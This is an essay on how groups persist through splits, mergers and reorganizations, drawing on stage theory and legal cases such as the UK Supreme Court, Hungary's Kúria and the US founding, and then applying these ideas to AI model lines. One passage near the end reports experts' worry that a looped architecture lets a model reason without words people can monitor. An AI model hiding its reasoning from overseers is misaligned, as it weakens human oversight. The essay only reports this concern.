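When a committee splits in two, the members of each new committee may say that theirs is the old one, and on one theory of groups they could all be right. August Faller, in *How groups persist* (2019), and Isaac Wilhelm, in *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups* (2022), defend versions of this theory, which resembles the philosopher Theodore Sider's account of material objects. It treats a group as a momentary stage. "The committee met last year" is true because a suitably related stage met last year, not because a single thing existed then and still exists now.

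### Groups that exist for a moment

For Wilhelm, a group is some people, or other things, at a time. Groups are identical only if they have the same members and exist at the same time. The nine justices on Monday are therefore a different group from the same nine on Tuesday, even if the Court's structure hasn't changed. Strictly speaking, no group exists at more than one time, so restructuring poses no special threat to a group's identity.

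A relation between stages makes statements about a group's past true. A stage at another time is a counterpart of the present group if no other group at that time is more similar to it, and the context of a conversation determines which similarities matter. If X is the present group and c is the context, Wilhelm's rule for the past tense is:

"X was F" is true in c ⟺ at some earlier time, a counterpart of X in c is F.

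This definition of a counterpart needs to require a minimum degree of similarity. Some group in 1700, perhaps a bench of English judges, was at least as similar to today's Supreme Court as any other group was at the time, so under the definition the Court had a counterpart in 1700. Yet Wilhelm wants "The U.S. Supreme Court used to not exist" to be true because the Court has no counterpart at some past times. Context has to determine how similar a counterpart must be. After most reforms there is only one plausible candidate for the old group, so this threshold largely determines whether people can truly say that the group survived.

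Structure affects the answer only by affecting similarity. At any moment, Ana, Ben and Carla are one group, even if they serve as both the prize committee and the building committee. But each committee's name brings different similarities to mind, so it can be true that the prize committee used to decide by majority and false that the building committee did. Asking which object a group's name picks out then becomes asking which similarities the name brings to mind. Wilhelm is undecided about whether this is the best account of committees that share all their members.

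Faller also uses counterparts but, according to Wilhelm, does not identify stages with collections of people. Faller's theory covers only social groups that common sense recognizes and that help explain things, whereas Wilhelm counts any collection as a group, including one made up of a trout and a turkey.

### One Court for a lawyer and another for a statistician

On this view, whether the Supreme Court survived its enlargement from nine justices to ten in 1863 depends on the purpose of the question. A lawyer in 1864 could correctly say that the Court had decided *Dred Scott* seven years earlier. For legal purposes, what matters is being the highest federal court, so the nine-member bench of 1857 is a counterpart of the Court of 1864. A statistician studying how ten judges divide when they vote could also correctly say that the Court was barely a year old. The number of votes matters most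 in that context, so the bench of 1857 is not a counterpart.

Wilhelm allows counterparts to differ even more in structure. For example, a merely possible Supreme Court with eight justices of equal rank and no chief may still be a counterpart of the actual Court. This example concerns how the Court could have been, but by the same standard, people could truly say that the Court had existed since 1789 even after a constitutional amendment abolished the office of chief justice.

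Faller argues that theories on which groups have stages explain this sensitivity to context better than their rivals do, but the rivals have their own explanations. A supporter of Fine's theory can say that the lawyer and the statistician are talking about different objects, only one of which can change its number of seats. Someone who thinks there was just one Court can say that the statistician was using "court" loosely to mean the ten-seat arrangement.

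### How much structure counts

Committees can be similar in structure or in members. Andrea Berber and Strahinja Đorđević (2021), in *Metaphysical Nature of Social Groups*, argue that how much structure matters relative to members can vary between types of group, and that this can affect whether a group persists. They start from the view that groups are realizations of structures, but a stage theorist can also use their claim.

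A simple formula illustrates it. Let s be the share of the old structure that a later group keeps, m the share of the old members, and w the weight of structure, all between 0 and 1:

similarity = w·s + (1 − w)·m

Suppose the prize committee breaks up. Ana carries on with two newcomers under the old rules, so s = 1 and m = 1/3. Ben and Carla start a panel with entirely different rules, so s = 0 and m = 2/3. Ana's committee is more similar to the old one than Ben and Carla's panel is whenever w, the weight given to structure, is greater than 1/4. A high weight seems right for a court or a prize committee, and a low one for some bands, where Ben and Carla would have the better claim to the name. A restructuring that would end a court might therefore leave a band intact, as long as the same musicians kept playing.

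If a group's type alone determines the weight, each group has one correct answer, whatever the context. A stage theorist can add that the weight may change with the speaker's purpose, even when the group is the same.

Lasagni discusses a related complaint by John Greenwood that theories of persistence are one-sided when they make either members or structure decisive for every group. Greenwood uses two counterexamples to attack the common claim that groups survive changes of members because they keep their structure or function. To take an imaginary case, the claim could fail if the three founders of a trio retired together and sold its name to three strangers, who took over their parts and played the same concerts. The structure and function would continue, but many listeners would say that the trio had ended.

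If they are right, keeping a structure is not always enough for survival. An organization chart is therefore not enough to judge a reform by, since a group may end even when its structure changes only slightly, if everyone in it leaves at the same time. It doesn't follow that a group can survive losing its structure.

### The Senate's committees in 1946

Committee reorganizations are a harder test, because they can combine several groups into one. President Harry Truman signed the Legislative Reorganization Act on August 2, 1946, and its committee reforms took effect when the next Congress began in 1947. According to the U.S. Senate's *A Modern Streamlined Institution*, the act cut the Senate's standing committees from 35 to 16. *Public Laws*, which draws on information from the National Archives, instead gives the Senate reduction as 33 to 15, and also reports a reduction from 48 to 19 in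 the House.

*The Operation of the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946* (1951) gives the same figures as the Archives and explains that the act dropped minor, inactive committees and merged those with related functions. The act did this by changing the rules of both chambers. Section 102 of the *Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) sets out the Senate's new standing committees.

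A committee print, also titled *Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946* (1946) and dated eleven days before Truman signed the act, shows what was to happen to the old Senate committees. These are some of its entries:

| Old committees | New committee |
|---|---|
| Education and Labor | Labor and Public Welfare |
| Indian Affairs; Irrigation and Reclamation; Mines and Mining; Public Lands and Surveys; Territories and Insular Affairs | Public Lands |
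| Audit and Control; Enrolled Bills; Library; Printing; Privileges and Elections; Rules | Rules and Administration |
| Claims | None (abolished) |

The reform merged five old committees into the new Committee on Public Lands. Two of them, Indian Affairs and Mines and Mining, were different committees in 1946. If each were numerically the same as Public Lands, they would also be the same as each other, so at most one of the five can have become Public Lands. The obvious candidate is Public Lands and Surveys, because the merged committee kept most of its name. On that reading, the reform gave one committee more work and ended the other four, but it could also be read as ending all five and founding a new one.

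A stage theorist can use different readings for different purposes. If a senator asked in 1947 which committee used to handle irrigation bills, the chair of Public Lands could truly answer "This one did," because in that context the old irrigation committee is a counterpart. For an archivist tracing the committee's name, the counterpart would be Public Lands and Surveys. Wilhelm also allows groups whose members are groups, so the five old committees together could be a counterpart of the new one. It would then be true that the committee used to be five committees, which is hard to make sense of if the committee must be a single thing throughout.

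### Faller's argument from splits

Lasagni assumes endurance, the view that a group is wholly present at every time it exists, partly because it allows a single group to have incompatible properties at different times, such as nine members and later ten. She adds that every theory of persistence faces the question of which changes a group survives. Faller argues that some endurance theories cannot explain splits.

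Suppose the Senate had later divided Public Lands into two equal committees, one for mines and one for irrigation, each with half of the members, staff and powers. An endurance theorist could describe this in several ways:

- The old committee became one of the halves. But the halves are equal, so there is no reason to pick either.
- The old committee ended. But it would presumably have survived if the Senate had abolished one half and kept the other, so it is odd that keeping both should end it. *Responding to historical injustices* reasons this way about a people that divides between a chief's two heirs.
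- There were two committees all along, with the same members in the same room, and the split separated them.

Faller finds it implausible that groups coincide in this way before they split. The same objection applies to the worm theory, on which a group extends through time and has stages as its parts. On that theory, the two later committees share their early stages, as two roads may share a stretch before a fork, so there were already two committees before the split. Stage theory implies that there was only one committee, with two later counterparts, so "This committee will handle mines" and "This committee will handle irrigation" were both true of it.

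Faller argues that splits and mergers really happen to social groups, in reply to philosophers who dismiss them as pathological cases. The act of 1946 provides a real example of a merger. But real reorganizations can be less symmetrical than the imaginary one. Only one of the five merged committees, Public Lands and Surveys, passed on its name, so an endurance theorist has some reason to say that it was the survivor.

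The argument also depends on how objectionable it is for two groups to coincide. Anyone who thinks the prize committee and the building committee are two groups with the same members already accepts some coincidence. But those committees hold separate votes under separate rules, while the two committees inside Public Lands would have cast every vote together until the split. A supporter of Fine's theory could say that their principles made them two groups, because those principles select different manifestations after the split, although nobody could have told the groups apart beforehand.

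Jacob Huls, in *Dissertation Summary*, an outline of a doctoral thesis at Saint Louis University, defends two alternatives against Faller's objections. Huls begins with the puzzle that the U.S. Senate of 2014 contained John McCain and today's does not, yet they are supposed to be the same Senate. An endurance theorist can relate membership to times, so that the Senate contains McCain in 2014 but not in 2025. A presentist, who thinks only present things exist, can say there is no Senate of 2014 to conflict with today's. The Supreme Court could likewise have nine seats in January 1863 and ten a year later without contradiction.

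These solutions explain how one group can change, but they don't determine what happens when a committee divides evenly. An endurance theorist could add a rule that a group ends whenever it leaves two equal successors. Whether the mines committee is the old committee would then depend on whether the Senate also keeps the irrigation committee. It would be strange for a person's survival to depend on someone else's existence in this way, but it is easier to accept for committees, since the Senate decides what happens to both the mines and irrigation committees.

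Huls also objects to four-dimensional theories, which explain persistence through stages or other temporal parts. Four-dimensionalists commonly hold that any things from any times make up something, because it is hard to draw a sharp line between collections that make up a further thing and those that don't. Huls replies that you would then be part of a group that contains you and all of the ancient Egyptians. The objection most clearly affects the worm theory, because a group that exists for only a moment need not combine people from different eras. Such strange groups would also trouble Wilhelm less than most, since Wilhelm thinks accounts of social groups should be as permissive as possible. Faller, who keeps to groups that common sense recognizes, has more reason to avoid them.

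*Persistence, Stage Theory And Speaking Loosely* raises another problem for stage theory in general, arguing that a momentary stage is too short to have the properties it needs and that its relations to other stages cannot make up for this. Courts illustrate the difficulty, since no bench can hear a case in an instant. The paper concludes that, under stage theory, nothing strictly persists and every claim of persistence is true only loosely. If so, the lawyer was only loosely right about *Dred Scott*.

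### Choosing a context to avoid a debt

If context can change whether a sentence about a group's past is true, a reorganized group might try to use this to avoid its obligations. After the prize committee switches to unanimity, its members might write to the winner that a committee's voting rule is what matters to them, so a different committee promised her the second installment.

The stage theorist's best answer is that context determines which relation people are talking about, but not which relations hold. Whatever the letter says, the present committee has the same charter, members and funds as the earlier one, and a vote under the old rule produced the new rule. If any of these connections is enough to pass on the debt, the committee owes the money in every context. Similarly, someone on holiday in a dry city can truly say "It isn't raining here" while the roof leaks at home. At most,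 the members have found a context in which "We promised" is false, which doesn't cancel the debt.

The members also cannot choose the context by themselves. The winner is asking about a promise, so the relevant connection is whichever one matters for keeping promises. Stage theory does not specify which connection that is, so morality or legal rules on obligations have to determine it.

*Responding to historical injustices* suggests a further constraint. Present-day Argentines who see themselves as continuing the community that gave them a constitution and public education cannot consistently disown that community when it comes to the evils of the Conquest of the Desert, the campaigns of the 1870s and 1880s that took land from indigenous peoples. By the same reasoning, the prize committee can't keep the old committee's funds and authority while disowning its promise. But a committee could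 consistently give up all three, so this constraint isn't enough to protect the winner.

The paper also describes a New Zealand dispute over fishing rights that colonizers had taken from Māori tribes. Many Māori later moved to cities and formed urban authorities to do what the tribes had done for them. The Court of Appeal ruled that the rights should go back to the tribes alone, because the urban authorities had not existed when the colonizers took the rights. In a context where function matters most, a stage theorist could say that the authorities did exist then, through their tribal counterparts. To be entitled to the fishing rights, the authorities would still have to show that continuing a tribe's function gives them a claim to what the tribe lost, as the paper suggests it may.

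Splits remain a difficulty for the stage theorist. If the prize committee divided into equal halves, the members of each could truly say "We promised," but the winner would have a right to only one installment. The stage theorist could make each half liable for the full amount until one of them paid, or divide the amount equally between them. The counterpart relation gives no reason to prefer either rule, because it treats the two halves alike.

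## Whether a restructuring must follow the group's own rules

On two of the views, the prize committee could also escape its promise to the winner by breaking its own rules. Lasagni requires the new structure to fall within the group's flexibility margins, and Roberta Ferrario and colleagues require it to result from a permitted action. If the charter forbids a unanimity rule and the members adopt one anyway, the change meets neither condition, so the committee that promised the winner a second installment no longer exists. If the members had changed the rule with permission, they would still owe her the money.

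The other views give no special role to whether the rules permit a change. On the strict view, any change of structure ends the committee, whether or not the charter allows it. Fine leaves open what a group's principle is, so a principle could select whatever arrangement the members actually follow. For a stage theorist, breaking a rule matters only if it makes the later group less similar to the earlier one in a respect that the context makes relevant.

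### Whom to blame for a forbidden change

Suppose the foundation learns in March that Ana, Ben and Carla have required unanimity since January, and that a candidate with two votes lost the prize as a result. Someone has plainly violated the charter, and Lasagni expects such a switch to bring sanctions. But on her view, it is hard to see which committee the foundation could reprimand. The old committee voted by majority until it ceased to exist, and the new one has always voted by unanimity. It is also unclear why a charter written for a different committee should bind the new one.

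The foundation could punish the three members individually, and sometimes that would be enough. But it may also want to order the committee to return to majority voting, and only a group that once voted by majority can return to it. If the members obey, Lasagni's view implies that either the old committee exists again or a third one has begun. It is much simpler to say that one committee broke its charter in January and complied again in March.

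The view also makes the charter's prohibition a strange rule. A group can normally break a rule that applies to it, but if adopting unanimity always produces a different committee, no committee bound by the prohibition can break it.

A defender of the requirement has a good reply. Lasagni also says that the members lack the ability to change the committee's structure unless the charter lets them change the rules. On this view, the January vote failed, much as a second wedding fails to marry someone who already has a spouse. The committee still decides by majority, the candidate with two votes won, and the members have been announcing the wrong results. The foundation therefore has a committee to reprimand, and that committee still owes the earlier winner her money. The model by Roberta Ferrario and colleagues supports the same reply. Its preconditions determine what an organization is able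 to do, so a forbidden vote would not count as an action of the organization.

This reply still ties survival to permission, but it gives up Lasagni's verdict that the committee voting by unanimity is a different group. It also assumes that a committee's structure consists of the rules in force rather than how its members behave. That is plausible for many official bodies. For example, three people who start calling themselves justices do not add three seats to the Supreme Court.

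The claim that the committee's structure has not changed becomes less plausible as time passes. Suppose the members go on requiring unanimity for thirty years, and the foundation knows this and describes the rule in its brochures. Hardly anyone would say that every candidate who received two votes in that time had actually won. At some point the structure has changed, although nobody with the power to change it ever decided to. The defender must then say either that the committee has ended, which raises the objection again, or that the foundation's long acceptance amounted to permission.

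The second answer fits Lasagni's theory well, since practices can be among a group's grounds. But it means that a change can become permitted after it has happened. It also makes the requirement much weaker, because almost any breach that lasts will eventually count as permitted.

### The Law Lords become justices

Real reorganizations have often raised the question of who is responsible for an earlier body's acts. Until 2009 the United Kingdom's highest court was a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, and its judges were known as the Law Lords. Parliament set out in the long title of the *Constitutional Reform Act 2005* to "establish" a Supreme Court and to "abolish" the appellate jurisdiction of the House of Lords. The Law Lords gave their last judgments on July 30, 2009, according to the UK Parliament, and the new court opened on October 1.

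Much stayed the same. Under section 24, in the part of the act headed *The Supreme Court*, the Law Lords then in office became judges of the new court, and the most senior of them became its president. Schedule 10 of the *Constitutional Reform Act 2005* dealt with unfinished business item by item:

- Parties could continue pending cases in the Supreme Court "as if they had been begun in that court."
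- Earlier judgments and orders had the same effect as if the Supreme Court had made them.
- Unpaid fees became payable under the corresponding rules of the new court.
- Money held for litigants, and certain liabilities connected with it, passed to an accounting officer.

These provisions would make little sense if the Supreme Court were the House of Lords, because a court doesn't need a statute to treat its own cases as having begun there. The House of Lords also still exists as a chamber of Parliament, so at most, one could claim that the Supreme Court is the old judicial committee under a new name.

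Schedule 10 doesn't support that claim, because it also applies to cases from the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a separate body that lost part of its jurisdiction to the new court. The Supreme Court can't be identical to two different committees, so the fact that a court continues a case doesn't show that the case began in that court.

A dispute over legal costs shows this arrangement in practice. In July 2008 the House of Lords ordered Lilian Pallikaropoulos, who had lost an appeal over the burning of tyres at a cement works, to pay her opponents' costs, for which they submitted bills of £55,810 and £32,290. The case reached the new UK Supreme Court as *R (on the application of Edwards and another) v Environment Agency* (2010). European law required that such proceedings not be "prohibitively expensive," and the justices doubted that the House had applied the right test. They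 suspended the order and referred the question to the European Union's Court of Justice.

Lord Hope, who gave the judgment, called the Supreme Court "a creature of statute" that had "inherited all the powers" of the House of Lords as the final court of appeal. He wrote that the obligation to comply with European law had rested on the House and now rested "in its turn" on the Supreme Court. People use such terms for a successor. The justices accepted the duty to correct a possible injustice but attributed the mistake to the House.

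The UK Supreme Court also treats House of Lords decisions much like its own. The House of Lords announced in 1966 that it could depart from its previous decisions, and the Supreme Court held in *Austin v Southwark* that this statement applied equally to it. But a successor can also take over a body of precedent, so this doesn't show that the two are the same court.

The British case is a problem for the view that a group survives any permitted restructuring. Parliament had the power to make the change, and the same judges carried on doing much the same work, yet Parliament described the result as a new court. It is hard to argue that Parliament described it wrongly, and that a court had merely moved and changed its name, when the court exists only because Parliament passed the act.

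### Hungary's Supreme Court becomes the Kúria

Hungary at first took the opposite approach. In 2011 the governing parties, which held two-thirds of the seats in Parliament, adopted a new constitution that gave the Supreme Court its historical name, the Kúria. The European Court of Human Rights' *Baka v. Hungary* (2016) describes in detail what followed. In April 2011 a governing-party politician said on the radio that only the institution's name would change and that its president would stay. In October the state secretary of justice said much the same.

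The president was András Baka, whom Parliament had elected in 2009 to a six-year term. Baka publicly criticized several government reforms, including a plan to lower judges' retirement age from seventy to sixty-two. In November 2011 members of Parliament proposed ending his term when the new constitution took effect. He lost the presidency on January 1, 2012, three and a half years early, but remained at the Kúria as head of one of its civil-law divisions.

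The other judges kept their posts too, although one lost the vice-presidency. A new rule required the Kúria's president to have five years' experience as a judge, and Baka's seventeen years on the European Court of Human Rights did not count. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, observed that the rule was worded generally but was in effect directed against one person.

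The legislation also divided the old institution's work. Baka had led both the Supreme Court and the National Council of Justice, which administered the courts. The Kúria became the legal successor for the administration of justice, and the president of a new National Judicial Office for the administration of the courts. Nearly all the judges could stay without new appointments, which is odd if the Kúria was a new court. But if it was the old court under another name, the change of name gave no reason to end Baka's term.

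The vice-president complained to Hungary's Constitutional Court and lost by eight votes to seven. The majority thought the reorganization had changed the leadership's work enough to justify ending his term, since the Kúria could now, among other things, review the legality of local councils' regulations. The dissenters answered that his position had not really changed.

Baka had more success in Strasbourg, where the European Court found violations of his right of access to a court and his freedom of expression, as Cannoot (2016) reports in *Baka v. Hungary*. *Baka v. Hungary (Eur. Ct. H.R.)*, a legal note on the judgment, reports that the Court did not think the president's tasks had changed fundamentally enough to justify ending the term. The Court could judge how much the office had changed without deciding whether the Kúria was numerically the same body as the Supreme Court.

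A group can remove an officeholder without creating a new institution. In July 2026 Hungary's Parliament amended the constitution to remove the head of state, Tamás Sulyok, as ABC News reported in *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). He stepped down within days, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026).

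The Strasbourg judgment is also a problem for Lasagni's suggestion that groups presumably do not survive unexpected changes that contradict one of their grounds. Hungary's old constitution committed the country to bringing its law into line with its international obligations. If those obligations were among the grounds of the Supreme Court's structure, the violation of Baka's rights would be a reason to think that the old court had ended. That seems to be the wrong kind of reason, because Baka's complaint was that lawmakers had mistreated the president of a court, and its merits don't depend on whether the old court survived or a new one replaced it.

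### A constitution adopted against the rules

In both of these cases, lawmakers acted under powers that their national constitutions gave them, but the founders of the United States did not. The Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, united thirteen states under a Congress in which each state had one vote. Article XIII required Congress and every state legislature to approve any alteration. The convention that Congress called in 1787 was meant only to revise the Articles, but the delegates wrote a new constitution. Its Article VII allowed it to take effect among the ratifying states once conventions in nine states had approved it. When the new government began work in 1789, North Carolina and Rhode Island had not ratified it.

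The new government nonetheless accepted the old one's commitments. Article VI of the Constitution made earlier debts "as valid against the United States under this Constitution, as under the Confederation." It also gave legal force to existing treaties, including the 1783 peace treaty with Britain. In *Penhallow v. Doane's Administrators* (1795), the Supreme Court let a federal court enforce a decree that the Confederation's court for captured ships had issued in 1783.

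James Madison defended both the breach of the Articles and the clause on debts in *Federalist* No. 43. He thought the clause only declared what was already true, and mocked the idea that a new form of government has the "magical effect" of dissolving a society's moral obligations. He appealed to necessity to explain how nine states could set aside an agreement among thirteen. He also suggested that when one party breaks a treaty, the others may treat it as void, and that the states had often broken the Articles.

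Madison treats the old union as dissolved in one of these arguments and its debts as still binding in the other. The arguments are compatible if he meant that the agreement among the states, and the Congress it created, could end while the political society that had borrowed the money continued. Grotius had distinguished a people from its form of government in much the same way.

Anyone who thinks that a restructuring must follow the group's own rules can easily accept that the old Congress ended in 1789 and that a different one replaced it. The survival of the United States itself is harder to explain. Later consent may have repaired the breach, since conventions in all thirteen states had ratified the Constitution by May 1790. If the repair took effect only then, the United States went out of existence in 1789 and came back when Rhode Island voted, which is hard to believe. If it worked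 backward, whether the country had survived in 1789 depended on a later vote that Rhode Island's convention passed by 34 to 32.

### States that outlast revolutions

Under a general rule of international law, a revolution or a new constitution does not by itself end a state, and the state's treaties continue to bind it. The rule covers changes of government, not the breakup of a state or its absorption by another. Governments have not always accepted the rule. In 1918 the Soviet government canceled the tsars' foreign debts, as some of the democrats in Aristotle's example wanted to cancel a tyrant's contracts.

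The Tinoco arbitration of 1923 is a well-known application. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917, introduced a new constitution and fell two years later. The restored government passed a law canceling many of his acts, and Britain objected on behalf of a bank and an oil company. William Howard Taft, then chief justice of the United States, arbitrated the dispute. He held that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica because it had controlled the country, even though it had come to power unconstitutionally.

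The oil company still lost its concession, because Tinoco's government had granted it in a way that violated Tinoco's own constitution. Taft used rules to decide whether the grant was valid, but not whether Costa Rica had survived the coup. Similarly, a decision can be invalid under the prize committee's charter without the people who made it becoming a different committee.

A defender of the permission requirement could reply that international law is among the grounds of a state. They could add that a revolution does not end a state under international law, so the change in Costa Rica in 1917 was permitted. But a state's constitution is surely among its grounds too, and Tinoco broke it. The reply works only if international law outranks the constitution on this point. The requirement would then survive, but all revolutions would be permitted, even though they looked like the clearest breaches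 of it.

### A company that changes its legal form

The Delaware Code's *Conversion of other entities to a domestic corporation* (2024) asserts sameness more directly than any of the other legal materials here. It allows a partnership, a limited liability company or a foreign corporation to become a Delaware corporation by filing two certificates. For the purposes of Delaware law, the corporation will then "be deemed to be the same entity as the converting other entity."

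Under the section, the corporation's existence counts as beginning when the earlier business began, even if that was decades before the conversion. The corporation keeps its debts, and Delaware law does not treat them as having been transferred. The earlier business ordinarily does not have to wind up its affairs, because the conversion continues its existence in a new form. So in Delaware a change of legal type doesn't require the dissolution that Roberta Ferrario and colleagues thought might be necessary.

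The statute also requires the business to approve the conversion before it takes effect, in the way that its governing documents or the applicable law provide. This roughly fits the decision-history view, since a permitted decision connects the partnership to the corporation.

But the corporation and the partnership are declared the same entity only for the purposes of Delaware law. The section allows that another jurisdiction's law may require the business to wind up. Suppose a court elsewhere treats the corporation as a new company. Each jurisdiction can apply its own rules to the corporation's taxes or contracts, but they cannot both be right about whether the corporation and the partnership are numerically one thing.

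### Whether the law settles identity or only inheritance

In all these cases, the law carried some things across the change and left others behind.

| Change | Did it follow the rules in force? | What carried over | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UK's highest court, 2009 | Yes, by act of Parliament | Judges, pending cases, earlier orders, court funds | The court's place in the House of Lords |
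| Hungary's highest court, 2012 | Under Hungarian law, but it violated Baka's rights | Most judges' posts, the work of judging | The president's and vice-president's terms, the administration of the courts |
| The United States, 1789 | No | Debts, treaties, an earlier decree | The old Congress, the rule that every state must agree to changes |
| A business converting in Delaware | The business must approve it under its own rules or applicable law | Debts, property, legal claims, the date of founding | The old legal form |

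If the Kúria is the old Supreme Court, it is that court for every purpose, including Baka's term. A law that treats judges, presidents and administrators differently therefore seems to be dividing up the old court's rights and duties rather than determining whether the Kúria is the same court. Words such as "as if" and "deemed" also suggest this, since lawmakers often use them to apply the legal consequences of a fact where the fact may not hold.

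The law may still bear on a corporation's identity. A corporation exists only because the law provides for it, so there may be no independent fact about whether it remains the same corporation for lawmakers to get wrong. Fine's grievance committee can outlast its first year partly because a university department decides that it should, and a legislature's decision could similarly help a company continue to exist. But no legislature could make two companies both identical to the original by declaring that they are.

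The way lawmakers arrange for duties to continue is some evidence of whether they are continuing a body or replacing it. A body that continues keeps all its debts and promises without anyone having to list them. If a new body replaces it, lawmakers have to name what passes to the new one, as the British Parliament did down to the unpaid fees. Delaware's statute starts by treating the entity as the same one and mentions debts and property to remove doubt, so it is better evidence of identity than anything in Schedule 10. Hungary's legislation named legal successors and divided the work between them, which suggests replacement, regardless of what the politicians had said on the radio.

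The American clause on debts is harder to interpret. Madison took it to confirm a duty that the same society already had, but a new country could have adopted the same clause to take on an old country's debts. Aristotle kept the question of a city's debts separate from the question of its identity for this reason. So the founding does not prove that a group can survive a restructuring that breaks its rules, although it is hard to find anyone who thinks that a second country called the United States began in 1789.

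The prize committee is stronger evidence, because a successor could take over the committee's debts but not the blame for breaking the charter.

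## What each view says when an AI model line changes architecture, modality or role

AI developers reorganize their products far more often than legislatures reorganize courts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offer at least one model line, a series of models that the developer presents as successive generations of one product or family. Since 2025 these companies have added tiers to their lines, combined separate series and given existing models new roles. Yet people speak of GPT or Claude as one thing that keeps improving, just as they speak of one Supreme Court since 1789.

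The five views come from philosophers writing about courts, companies and clubs, so any verdict on a model line is an inference from their theories. That inference requires first deciding what in a model line corresponds to the seats of a court.

### Tiers as seats

OpenAI's model names suggest that its capability tiers are nodes, and that each generation supplies models to fill them. In the name GPT-5.6 Sol, the number identifies the generation and "Sol" a capability tier, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as fast and affordable. When GPT-6 Luna came out in September 2026, a new model took over an existing tier, much as Barrett took over Ginsburg's seat. If OpenAI abolished Luna or added a tier below it, the nodes themselves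 would change.

Tiers are only one of five features that could count as the structure of a model line:

- The architecture, or design of the network inside each model.
- The modalities, meaning the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text, images and sound.
- The division into sizes or tiers.
- The components of a deployed system, such as several models and a program that chooses among them.
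- The job that the developer gives the model.

Tiers and system components fit Ritchie's idea of a structure best, because they are positions, or nodes, whose relations help determine what the occupant is meant to do. Modalities resemble a court's jurisdiction. If every Luna model has to accept images, that requirement belongs to the node, and dropping it would be a change of powers like the one made by the Judges' Bill of 1925. A model's job is a function. Lasagni counts functions as part of structure, while Epstein gives reasons not to.

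Architecture differs from modality and role because it is the internal makeup of a model. It corresponds to a justice's anatomy rather than to the number of seats on the court, so by this analogy even a radical change of architecture only puts a different kind of occupant in the same node. Someone who treats a single model as the whole will disagree, because the layers of the network are then its parts and rearranging them is a restructuring. Fine's theory allows both descriptions, since an engine can get new parts while the car still consists of the same engine and wheels.

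### New designs under old names

Google changed the architecture of its Gemini line in 2024, when it built Gemini 1.5 as a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them on each piece of text, whereas a dense network uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, every time.

By 2026, a single generation of Google's open models, Gemma 4, included both a dense model with 31 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 26 billion. A third version, with 12 billion, takes in images and sound without the separate encoders that usually convert them first. If models had to share an architecture to belong to the same line, Gemma 4 would be several lines. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of the company's models, also places RecurrentGemma and DiffusionGemma in the Gemma family, although their names indicate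 different designs.

GPT-6 Astra may have brought a less familiar design into the GPT line in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth," in which text passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its input through 22 blocks twice, for 44 steps, while storing parameters for only 22. Safety experts worry that more of the reasoning then happens without words that people can monitor. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

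Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but points out that there was no official confirmation and that outsiders can't inspect the model. So if a line's identity depended on architecture, the public would not know whether Astra belonged to the same line as GPT-5.

A change of modality can alter the structure of a deployed system as well as a model's abilities. Before 2024, a spoken conversation with ChatGPT passed through three models, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to compose a reply and one to read it aloud. GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024, could do all three jobs in a single network. Someone who counts each model as a node will say that three nodes became one, while someone who considers only the main model will say that it gained the ability to listen and speak.

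Not all developers have kept moving toward a single network. The Gemini list for 2026 includes separate cards for audio and image models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, all Gemma 4 models handle text and images, but only some handle audio.

### Several models behind one name

The clearest restructuring came on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes it as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones and a router that quickly selects between them. The selection depends on the request's complexity, the tools it needs and whether the user has asked the model to think hard. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answer instead.

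OpenAI matched six earlier models with successors in the GPT-5 system. GPT-4o was matched with gpt-5-main and OpenAI o3 with gpt-5-thinking, and the other four pairs are smaller or more powerful variants. One of the six successors, gpt-5-thinking-pro, is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that lets it do more computation in parallel, so the same network succeeds two earlier models.

The change also brought together two series that OpenAI had named separately, the GPT models and the "o" reasoning models. It resembles the Senate's 1946 merger of its committees, except that each old model has its own successor. It is more like a company that puts two departments under a new director but keeps their staffs separate.

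OpenAI planned to go further and integrate these abilities into one model. The division of labor between nodes would become a division within a single occupant, or disappear. A mixture-of-experts network already has a router inside it, so engineers can put much the same arrangement inside a model or outside it. If only the outer arrangement counts as structure, whether a change is a restructuring could depend on an engineering choice that users never notice.

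### A new top tier, a split and a new job

Anthropic added a more capable tier of models to its Claude line in April 2026, when it gave a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview. At the June launch, Anthropic explained that it was releasing one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for selected partners. The system card describes them as "two configurations" of a single model (Anthropic, 2026).

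The new tier also gave an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, the additional role of answering requests about hacking, biology or chemistry that Fable 5's classifiers flag. By late 2026 a new model had taken over the public position, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents it as the next generation for the hardest technical work.

In the GPT line, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship in June 2026, had two successors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, and Astra took over the top position. GPT-6 Sol, released later that month, kept the Sol name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline for both. The two successors differ greatly in some areas, such as writing working exploits for recently disclosed security flaws, where Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time in a test and GPT-6 Sol at most 5.5 percent.

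A model is the flagship only in relation to the other tiers, so the node that OpenAI calls Sol had changed by the end of September even though its name had not. GPT-6 Sol is therefore not simply a new model in an old node. GPT-6 Luna comes closer to that.

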